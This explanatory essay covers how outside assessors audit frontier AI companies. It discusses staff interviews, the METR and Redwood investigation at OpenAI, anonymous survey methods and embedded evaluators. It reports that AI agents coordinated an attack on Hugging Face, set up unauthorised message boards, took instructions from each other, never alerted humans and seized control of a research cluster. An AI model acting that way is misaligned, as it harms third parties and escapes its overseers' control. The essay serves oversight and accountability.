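2. Tell me everything you remember from then until you stopped working on it, even if it seems unimportant. I won't interrupt.
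3. This is the order of events as I understood it. What have I got wrong, and what happened in this gap?
4. When you first read the alert, what did you think was going on? What made you think so?
5. Had you seen alerts like it before? What did those turn out to be?
6. At what point did it become clear that the run would continue? Who was involved, and what did each of them say?
7. What would stopping it have required? Whose agreement would you have needed?
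8. Suppose the same alert had come on a Tuesday morning with no deadline near. What, if anything, would have gone differently?
9. When did you last see someone stop a run? What happened afterwards?
10. What do you know about this now that you didn't know then, and how did you find out?
11. Which messages, tickets or logs would show what you've described?
12. Who saw it differently at the time? Who else should I talk to?

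The ninth question probably reveals more about the company than any of the others. If an engineer can't remember anyone ever stopping a run, that shows how the company works in practice, whatever the written policy allows. The question also lets the engineer talk about somebody else, which is easier for people who are loyal to their team or worried about a colleague. Loyalty is a general difficulty in interviews, because staff often believe in the company's mission and own part of the company, and few want an outsider's report to blame a colleague. Asking what made a decision reasonable at the time tends to work better than asking who was at fault.

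None of the questions mentions that the alarm was real, because wording can change what people report even when they are trying to be accurate. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. The average estimate was about 41 miles an hour when the question used the word "smashed" and 34 when it used "hit". Asking an engineer "Didn't the probing worry you?" would have a similar effect. So would the heading on Anthropic's staff survey that METR criticised for showing which answer the company expected.

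Hindsight can distort both the interviewee's memory and the assessor's judgment. Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a war and told some of them how it ended. Those people rated the ending they had been given as more likely than others did, and thought they would have predicted it. An engineer who now knows about the break-in may remember having had doubts, or may insist that nobody could have known. The assessor also knows about the break-in, and will find the June alert more alarming than it looked among the other alerts that weekend. Going through the timeline in order helps a little. It also helps to ask for the other alerts from that weekend and compare them with the June one.

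### Recording and checking back

It is best to have two interviewers, so one can take notes while the other listens. A recording is more accurate than notes, but people speak less freely when they know they are being recorded, and a court might later order the assessor to hand the recording over. The notes should separate what the person saw from what they heard from others and what the interviewer concluded.

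After the interviews, the assessor sends each person a summary of their own interview to correct before anyone else at the company sees it. Some people will add things they remembered later, and some will want to soften a remark. When someone softens a remark, the assessor should keep the original version and ask why they changed it. The assessor also requests the records each person mentioned, and asks further questions if the records don't match what the person said.

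Notes from an interview on company premises may end up on company systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research wrote part of their first draft inside OpenAI in July 2026. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI sent the draft and other material the investigators had collected to their outside accounts the next morning. Keeping material on company systems is an understandable security measure when it includes unpublished model transcripts, but those systems would be a poor place for notes of what an engineer said in confidence about a manager.

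### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

That investigation is the best public example of outsiders questioning staff at a frontier AI company soon after an incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, on contract to METR, worked with Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. The plan was for two days on site, but they spent six after OpenAI invited them back twice in August. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

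METR had published its own idea of a proper investigation the day before the agreement. As summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, outsiders would trace the misbehaviour back to its causes in training and judge whether the company's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR allowed that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner, and the agreement with OpenAI was for something of that kind. It covered seven questions:

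1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks, contribute?

The first six resembled questions on METR's own list. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, remediation plans and own investigation. The period nominally ran from 26 June to 13 July, including the alert of 27 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

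The investigators chose interviewees to suit this remit. They asked to speak to researchers who were investigating the incident, and spoke to nine in some depth, about eight of them on the first visit. They wanted to know how the researchers interpreted the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put together the data it was sharing. The researchers could offer expert explanation more than first-hand accounts, because unless they happened to be on call in June, they would have learned about the alert from records and colleagues.

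Guides like these save a lot of time. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and OpenAI's researchers could point out passages worth reading. One of those researchers helped examine some 18.8 million entries from the software service that weren't in the dataset the investigators worked with directly. But outsiders who rely on the company's own investigators for guidance may also pick up their theories. Readers can't easily judge how far this happened, because the report's long appendix on methods explains how the investigators sorted messages and reconstructed timestamps but not how they ran the interviews.

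### What the interviews added

Several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up various kinds of improvised message boards without permission since at least May 2026. Transcripts from July could not have shown this earlier behavior. It suggests that the July episode was part of an established pattern, which is a more serious problem than one evaluation going wrong.

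The statement appears in a footnote, presumably because the question of a wider pattern was out of scope. OpenAI's Black Hat talk also dated the message boards to May, which is some corroboration, but weaker than it looks because the speakers and the researchers may have relied on the same internal inquiry. An assessor with more freedom to ask questions could have asked each researcher which boards they had personally seen and whom they had told. The answers might have explained why the leaders in charge of incidents hadn't heard about the boards.

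Another researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took instructions from one another so readily. Investigating this was also out of scope, so in Greenblatt it remains one person's suggestion. Still, it gave outsiders a specific question to ask OpenAI that they might not have thought of otherwise.

The report separates what the investigators checked from what OpenAI "stated" or "attested", such as the claim that nobody had redacted the transcripts. The nine researchers are anonymous, which protects them, but readers can't tell whether "multiple researchers" means two or seven.

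### How repeat visits corrected the first dataset

The investigators' most useful questions were about the data itself. On the first visit, OpenAI selected about 80 transcripts to give them, along with a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the full copy of the board late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they couldn't reach confident conclusions.

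On 3 August the assessors proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying the full set would take a long time to assemble.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the assessors learned how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. It had searched for signs of steps in the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. Such a search creates selection bias in the records, rather than in the people interviewed, because it finds agents doing what the company already knows about and is likely to miss others that helped prepare the break-in.

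The investigators then tested how much was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. After allowing for matches it had missed, it estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

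In response, OpenAI collected a fuller set with one simple search for any agent that had used the board during the period. The investigators repeated their test on the third visit, on 15 and 16 August. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and another six to a likely author.

The extra data changed the investigators' interpretation as well as their numbers. They had thought one recurring label on the board referred to a phase of some joint project, but learned that it was an agent's name. Cotra recalled in *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, that they had at first thought perhaps three models were involved. Even after two visits, they couldn't tell whether the agents' elaborate coordination was real or a sort of play-acting. They needed the fuller transcripts to follow a project from the agent that proposed it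 through the others that worked on it. Nearly all the analysis in the published report comes from the last two days on site.

If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the public would have had a cautious report based on a minority of the evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back and for helping to show that its first selection was inadequate. But it didn't have to offer the return visits, and the next company might not. An assessor could ask for a contract that guarantees return visits and the right to know what search produced each dataset and to test it with a random sample.

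### Who set the terms

Some readers objected to calling this investigation independent, because OpenAI had set the dates, could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms, and decided whether the investigators came back. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra for the Dwarkesh Podcast, pointed out that METR had not examined the training that led to the episode or the episode's most alarming part, the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of those days.

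The redactions were fairly substantial. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

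The drafting was lopsided too. OpenAI received six versions of the investigators' report between 1 and 21 August, and commented on structure, emphasis and tone as well as facts. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report until it came out on the same day as theirs, and checking it was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. It is fine for a company to learn from its assessors, but these assessors had no chance to object before publication to how OpenAI used their work.

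In their reply, METR's investigators conceded that they knew a report could discourage companies from letting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims. They also argued that bringing in researchers while the company was still investigating was very valuable, and that OpenAI's staff had been forthcoming at a busy time. Cotra added on the podcast that METR has no formal authority and works through contracts with companies that want it there. Platformer also described the access as voluntary.

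This is a reasonable defence of the findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI. About 700 agents joined an attack on another company, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. The defence is weaker when applied to the scope. METR could have refused the terms, but then the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account, so accepting them seems right. It would be a mistake, though, to read the result as a verdict on how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings, because the investigators were not allowed to give one. To find out how staff handled them, an assessor would need a couple of hours with each person who dealt with the June alert, without a manager in the room.

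## Surveys that protect the person answering

An assessor can learn from an interview why one engineer let a test continue after an alarm, but needs to survey all the engineer's colleagues to learn how many have done the same. However, if people could be fired for truthfully answering "yes", many will answer "no", and the assessor won't know how many.

### Why promising anonymity isn't enough

Surveys usually try to protect people by promising that nobody will find out who said what. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such promises work. Interviewers phoned garment workers in Bangladesh outside working hours to ask about harassment by supervisors, and gave every worker strong assurances of confidentiality. When interviewers asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. Both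 figures nearly quadrupled when the researchers changed how they recorded the answers so that a leaked record could not show who had complained.

Staff have good reasons to doubt a promise of anonymity. They can't check it, the company may be paying the survey firm, and a few details about someone's job can identify them without a name. Even if everyone keeps the promise, the company may act on the answers in a way that hints at who gave them. If the company sends a manager of five people on a training course after a survey, the manager can guess that one of the five complained.

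Stanley Warner thought that reassuring respondents had limited benefit, so *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed asking them to reveal less.

### Randomised response

In Warner's method, the person answering uses a spinner that the interviewer can't see. The spinner picks one of two opposite statements. For staff at an AI company, they might be:

- "In the past year, I have seen a colleague ignore a safety alarm that should have stopped a test."
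- "In the past year, I have not seen a colleague ignore a safety alarm that should have stopped a test."

The person says "yes" if the chosen statement is true of them and "no" if it isn't. The interviewer never learns which statement it was, so a "yes" doesn't show that the person has seen anything.

The assessor can still estimate the total. Suppose the spinner picks the first statement with probability *p*, and a share *s* of staff have seen the problem. Those staff say "yes" when the first statement comes up, and everyone else says "yes" when the second does. The expected share of "yes" answers, *y*, is therefore:

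*y* = *sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for *s* gives the estimate:

*s* = (*y* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

Say an assessor surveys 100 people, picked at random from a large company, with *p* set at 0.75, and 35 say "yes". The estimated share who have seen the problem is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.5 − 1), or 20%. This is because about 25 people would say "yes" if nobody had seen the problem and about 75 would if everybody had, and 35 is a fifth of the way from 25 to 75.

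The protection is partial. If the true share is 20%, someone who says "yes" has a 43% chance of having seen the problem, and someone who says "no" has an 8% chance. Setting *p* closer to 0.5 protects each person more, but at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information.

The method also makes the estimate much less precise. With *n* respondents, its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is √(*y*(1 − *y*)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1). In the example this is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4 for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 39%, so the assessor couldn't tell whether ignoring alarms was rare or routine. The assessor would need about 570 respondents to match the precision of the truthful direct question.

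### The problem with small companies and teams

A large company can survey more people to make up for the noise, but a small one doesn't have enough staff to do this. If all 100 employees of a company answer a direct question truthfully, the result is exact. If they use the spinner instead, the standard error would be 8.7 points. It would be 22 points for a group of 16, the number of staff in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, and 27 points for a team of ten. If only two people in a team of ten said "yes", the formula would give an estimate of minus 10%. Warner acknowledged that estimates could fall below zero or above 100%, but thought this unlikely in large samples.

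Randomised response is only worth using if a direct question would get a lot of false answers. Suppose 20% of staff have seen the problem and everyone is honest when they use the spinner. By Warner's formulas, a survey of 100 people is more accurate with randomised response than with a direct question only if more than about 45% of those who have seen the problem would deny it when asked directly. With 1,000 people, the threshold falls to about 14%.

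Surveys of this kind are better suited to questions about things that people in many teams could have experienced, such as pressure to rush a safety test. Interviews are a better way to learn about particular incidents. If six people at a company of 3,000 know about an incident, they make up 0.2% of staff, which is too few for any such survey to detect.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's sensitive answer in a total. The assessor splits staff at random into two groups. The first group gets a few harmless statements, such as "I changed teams this year" and "I worked last weekend", and the second gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. People report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, the difference suggests that the sensitive statement is true of 20% of staff.

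List experiments don't need a spinner, but the harmless statements add noise. With 100 staff and four harmless statements, each true of half of them, the standard error would be about 21 points. Choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person reduces this error. The method doesn't protect anyone to whom every statement applies, because reporting the maximum reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them.

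Both methods also depend on people following the instructions. *Sex, lies, and measurement* (Chuang, Dupas and colleagues, 2021) tested this in surveys on sexual and reproductive health in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, and found that many people apparently did not follow them.

This is a bigger problem in a workplace where people fear retaliation. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that in theory randomised response is then no better than a direct question. A worried employee can say "no" whatever the spinner shows. As more people do this, each remaining "yes" becomes more suspicious, which gives others a reason to say "no". List experiments have a similar weakness, since a manager could tell staff to report the lowest plausible number.

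### Hard garbling

Hard garbling solves this problem by having the survey system do the randomising instead of the respondent. Staff answer an ordinary yes-or-no question. The system records every "yes" as "yes", but also records a set share of the "no" answers as "yes". Even if everyone said "no", the records would contain plenty of "yes" answers, so a recorded "yes" proves little about what that person said.

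If the system changes a share *g* of the "no" answers and the recorded share of "yes" is *r*, the estimate is:

*s* = (*r* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

For example, if 20 out of 100 people say "yes" and the system changes a fifth of the other 80 answers, it records 36 as "yes". The estimate is (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 20%.

The assessor can reduce the noise by fixing the number of changes. The system picks exactly 20 of the 100 people beforehand and records their answers as "yes" whatever they say, instead of giving each answer a 20% chance of being changed. The table compares the methods when the true share is 20% and everyone follows the instructions.

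| Method | Standard error: 100 people sampled from a large company | Standard error: all 100 staff of a small company | Chance that a person recorded as "yes" has seen the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, answered truthfully | 4 points | 0 | 100% |
| Randomised response, *p* = 0.75 | 9.5 points | 8.7 points | 43% |
| List experiment, four harmless statements | about 21 points | about 20 points | Depends on the total the person reports |
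| Hard garbling, exactly 20 people picked in advance | 4.5 points | 2 points | 56% |

Hard garbling protects people slightly less than the spinner in this comparison. Picking a third of the people in advance instead of a fifth would make the protection equal, and the standard error for the large company would still be only about 5 points. This is a big improvement for a small company.

Fixing the number of people the system records as "yes" regardless of their answer can reveal real complaints if the records leak. A manager who knows that the system picked two people in a team of ten, and sees three recorded as "yes", can conclude that at least one person really did complain.

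Staff also have to trust whoever runs the survey, because they can't see whether the system changes any answers. With Warner's spinner, they control the randomising themselves. Boudreau and colleagues therefore accept that randomised response may be better for a one-off survey by an organisation that people don't know well. An outside assessor on a first visit to an AI company is in that position, while one who returns every year has more chance to earn trust.

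### The trial in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling with a clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to hear more from workers. Their interviewers surveyed 2,245 workers at two factories. They asked some workers directly whether their supervisor had threatened or harassed them in the past year, and used hard garbling with the others, at a rate of one in five. They explained the method first and told workers that if they answered "yes", theirs would never be the only "yes".

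Hard garbling raised reports of physical harassment by 4.4 percentage points and of sexual harassment by 4.8, both from under 2%. Reports of threats rose by 4.5 points, from 9.9%. The relative increase for physical harassment was 290%, which is so large mainly because the starting rate was low.

The researchers tried two other ways to reassure workers. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and some left out questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither had a clear effect, so an assessor who can't use garbling has little reason to expect a friendly manner to make up for it.

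The workers averaged less than seven years of schooling, but most seem to have understood the method. Only 8.8% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers as having answered "no", hard garbling still raised reporting by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

It is less clear whether workers responded to the garbling itself or to the reassuring way interviewers described it. One result favours the garbling. Interviewers also asked all the workers directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and those who had just heard hard garbling explained were no more likely to say "yes". If the explanation had simply made them trust the researchers more, it should have affected this answer too. Boudreau and colleagues admit that this doesn't settle the matter, and suggest repeating the trial with the same wording but changing only one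 answer in 100. A registered follow-up, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, sets out to compare higher and lower garbling rates at several factories.

In the trial, one interviewer understood the procedure for entering answers but didn't follow it. The researchers discovered this by checking the data, and they had to discard 101 interviews. Assessors should watch for the same problem.

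Even when the method works, a garbled answer is weak evidence about any one person or team. Boudreau and colleagues think it could justify sending a manager to a training course but not firing one. At an AI company, a high figure for ignored alarms would be a good reason to ask for the alarm logs, but not to accuse a particular team.

### Do these methods produce more accurate answers?

Boudreau and colleagues had no way to check whether the extra complaints were true. Like many researchers in this field, they assumed that people might hide harassment but would not invent it, so more reports meant more accurate results. That assumption is plausible in Bangladeshi factories, where complaining carries a heavy stigma. But a survey method can also produce more "yes" answers by confusing people.

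In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) checked survey answers about cheating against estimates of how many people had cheated. They recruited 6,505 people online and had them play one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. In the first game, players privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. Since one in six should have won by chance, the researchers could work out that about a quarter had cheated. The second game recorded the rolls, and only about 5% cheated. The researchers then asked players whether they had been honest, either directly or through one of three kinds of randomised response.

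Only about 10% of the cheats in the first game admitted it when asked directly. Two of the randomised methods did no better, or not clearly better. With the third, called the crosswise model, nearly 30% of the cheats admitted it. This method pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether your mother's birthday is in January or February, and people say only whether their two answers are the same or different.

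However, the crosswise model also wrongly estimated that about 11% of the honest players in the first game had cheated, and about 12% in the second. In the second game, the direct question gave roughly the right total cheating rate, while the crosswise model overestimated it by about 8 percentage points. Overall, none of the three methods was more accurate than asking directly.

Careless answers could produce errors like these. The crosswise model uses the same formula as Warner's spinner, with the probability of a "yes" to the birthday question in place of *p*. Under that formula, half of the people who answer at random appear to have the sensitive trait. If one person in ten answers at random, the estimate will be about 5% even when the true figure is zero.

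Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, had found the same problem with a simpler check. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel about two things almost none of them could have experienced. The crosswise model estimated that 8% had received a donated organ and 5% had suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Among those asked directly, nobody reported a transplant and two reported the disease. The researchers found several possible causes, including people skimming the instructions, but none explained all of the errors.

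False positives of this size could account for much of the crosswise model's apparent success. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas compared it with direct questions on 141 items and found an average difference of 4.88 points, which is no larger than the false estimate for Chagas disease.

Some evidence favours the crosswise model. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, told some of the 1,946 students in their study to give answers that made them look good. This badly distorted the direct answers about a traffic offence but had no effect on the crosswise ones. So crosswise answers seem hard to fake. But if people can't work out how to fake an answer, some of them may also not know how to answer truthfully.

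A more recent study suggests that the problem extends beyond the crosswise model. Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025), in *Lies in disguise*, surveyed 3,383 businesses in Uganda about whether they had complied with tax rules, and compared the answers with tax records. List experiments and randomised response were about as accurate as the direct question, because they produced fewer lies but more mistakes. They looked like the best methods only under the usual rule that more admissions are better. The estimates also differed between methods by far more than their standard errors would suggest, so an assessor should treat the standard errors in the table above as a minimum.

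Hard garbling has an advantage here, because people answer a plain question and have no puzzle to get wrong. It would still be sensible to include a statement that can't be true of anyone, as Höglinger and Diekmann did, such as having worked at an office the company doesn't have. If 6% of staff appear to have worked there, a finding that 8% have seen ignored alarms means very little. At a large company, the assessor could also ask a random group of staff the question directly. A big gap between the two results might show that people are afraid to speak, provided the estimate for the impossible statement is near zero.

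### Information escrows

These surveys estimate how common a problem is, but they don't give the assessor a case to investigate. An information escrow can provide one while reducing the risk people take by complaining first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) developed the idea mainly for sexual harassment, where a single accuser may have only their word against the accused's.

Someone with a complaint gives it to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until a set number of other people have made a matching one. If the number is two, the intermediary waits until there are three complaints about the same person, then sends them to the authorities together. Nobody using the escrow knows whether their complaint is the first or the one that will trigger the release.

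Escrows also make complaints more convincing. Once an accusation is public, later accusers may copy it, or reinterpret their own experiences because of the publicity. People who use an escrow don't know what others have said, so if several describe the same unusual details, their accounts corroborate each other unless they coordinated.

The main drawback is that some complaints are never matched. An escrow could even reduce the number of problems that come to light if people who would otherwise have complained openly use it instead. Ayres and Unkovic think escrows are most useful where people are reluctant to report real wrongdoing and more than one person is likely to know about it.

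On the second point, an escrow open to a whole team would have a better chance of finding a match than the Bangladeshi survey suggests. Where at least one worker in a team reported sexual harassment, the estimated chance that a second did was only 8%. It was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that escrows would probably not help isolated victims like these. But their figures come from about seven surveyed workers per team, and teams averaged 53 members. At their estimated sexual harassment rate of 7.7%, a team of 53 would have about four victims.

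Many safety problems at AI companies probably have several witnesses. At least two OpenAI employees were worried enough about the monitoring of new models to email executives, so an escrow that needed two matching reports could have passed their concern to an assessor. Matching these reports would be harder than matching harassment complaints, which name a person. One engineer might report that nobody reads the alerts at weekends, and another that the monitoring team is too small. The intermediary would have to decide whether those are the same problem. A fixed list of topics would make this easier, but it would miss problems that nobody had thought to list.

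Delay is a more serious concern. A harassment report can still be useful a year later, but a report about a model that is running now may not be. Ayres and Unkovic would let people complain directly at any time, even after using the escrow. AI company staff would need that option, because the only engineer to notice a dangerous fault might never get a match.

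## Outside assessors working inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months, with some of the access that staff have. A survey can show that many engineers have seen a colleague ignore an alarm, but an assessor has to be there to see what else was happening at the time and how the team talked about it afterwards. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded assessors, and by December Anthropic had come much closer than OpenAI to keeping its promise.

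### What being there adds

Donald Roy, a sociologist, spent most of a year in the 1940s operating a drill in an American machine shop that paid by the piece. As Roy recounted in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), other operators warned him not to turn in more than about $1.25 worth of work an hour, because management would then cut the piece rate. Even if the shop's production records were accurate, someone who had only the records could easily have taken $1.25 an hour for the most a good operator could earn.

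An AI company's alert log could mislead in the same way. It might show that staff closed every alert within an hour, when the team usually closes alerts first and looks into them later, if at all. Someone who sits with the team for a month will probably notice this habit.

Neither Roy's bosses nor his workmates knew he was doing research, an advantage that embedded assessors lack. Staff at an AI company will know who the assessors are and may be on their best behaviour for a week or two, but few people can keep that up for months, especially when a release is running late.

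Being on site also makes it easier to ask questions. An assessor who has to go through a company contact will save questions for things that already look important, while one who sits nearby can ask what somebody meant by "the usual noise" and get an answer in a minute. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

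The Hugging Face incident suggests how much this could matter. One OpenAI team knew about the agents' message board weeks before the leaders in charge of incidents did. An outsider who had lunch with that team in June might have heard about the board and asked who else knew. But the outsider might also have failed to see why the board mattered, or had lunch with a different team.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, and that such tests could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. For example, it matters whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and what staff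 do when a monitor finds something. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) similarly says that embedded evaluators can watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees.

### What it puts at risk

Nearly everything an embedded assessor uses belongs to the host. Anthropic gave METR's team company hardware and workspace, and OpenAI agreed to do the same for Transluce. A company can usually see which files a visitor has opened on its machines. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Refusing payment removes much of the financial dependence. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. But it is hard to see how an assessor who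 works on the host's laptop can be operationally independent of the host.

Assessors may also come to sympathise with the company, which is harder to prevent by contract. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside, and adds that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

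The last of these points seems the strongest. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, such as its view that the company had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, so friendship has not obviously softened its assessments. It is also hard to find people who understand frontier models and have no friends who build them. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023 and later worked on alignment evaluations at OpenAI, which Apollo now assesses. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can address a recent job but not a shared social circle.

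A company can also let assessors in but show them very little. An assessor with access to only one project's files will mostly learn about that project and overhear little about the others. In a post quoted by NPR, Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

### From pledges to contracts

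Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The team would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others joined. On 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same kind of access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge.

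The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Anthropic summarises it, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a much looser promise, which a company could keep without letting any assessor work inside it. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling the accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

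Anthropic's first announced partner was Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, which could pay for far more people than the non-profit groups have. But Accenture earns money when its clients adopt AI, so it has less incentive than a non-profit to publish findings that might discourage them. In the announcement, Anthropic conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

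OpenAI published its own principles four days later. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles invite assessors to examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of an activity. Assessors would also ask whether the team followed the conditions in a safety case, which is hard to answer from documents alone. The company would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

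On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes reported that the team has six people in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) also stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

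Three weeks later METR published its heavily redacted assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. So even excellent access didn't settle the question, and the redactions kept other experts from interpreting the evidence themselves. NPR noted that the report still raised concerns in the field about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds its own successors, and that some people called for new regulation.

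OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models covertly work against their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
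- **Transluce** is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's work is the least like an assessment, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, but he was still glad of it. He took some comfort from a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy the company for more than $5 billion.

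### How the agreements compare

The table covers the three arrangements with the clearest public terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out many of OpenAI's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | From October 2026; Amodei pledged ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
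| People | Six | Six | Number not announced |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff; the two sides disagree about the scope | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety case documents |
| Payment | METR takes none | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | None; OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace |
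| Who approves the assessor's staff | — | — | OpenAI, which can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, without a veto | Two reports; special rule for what employees say | One report, on released models only; unredacted findings go to an oversight committee |
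| Appeal | — | OpenAI's protocols provide for dispute resolution | To OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the oversight committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |

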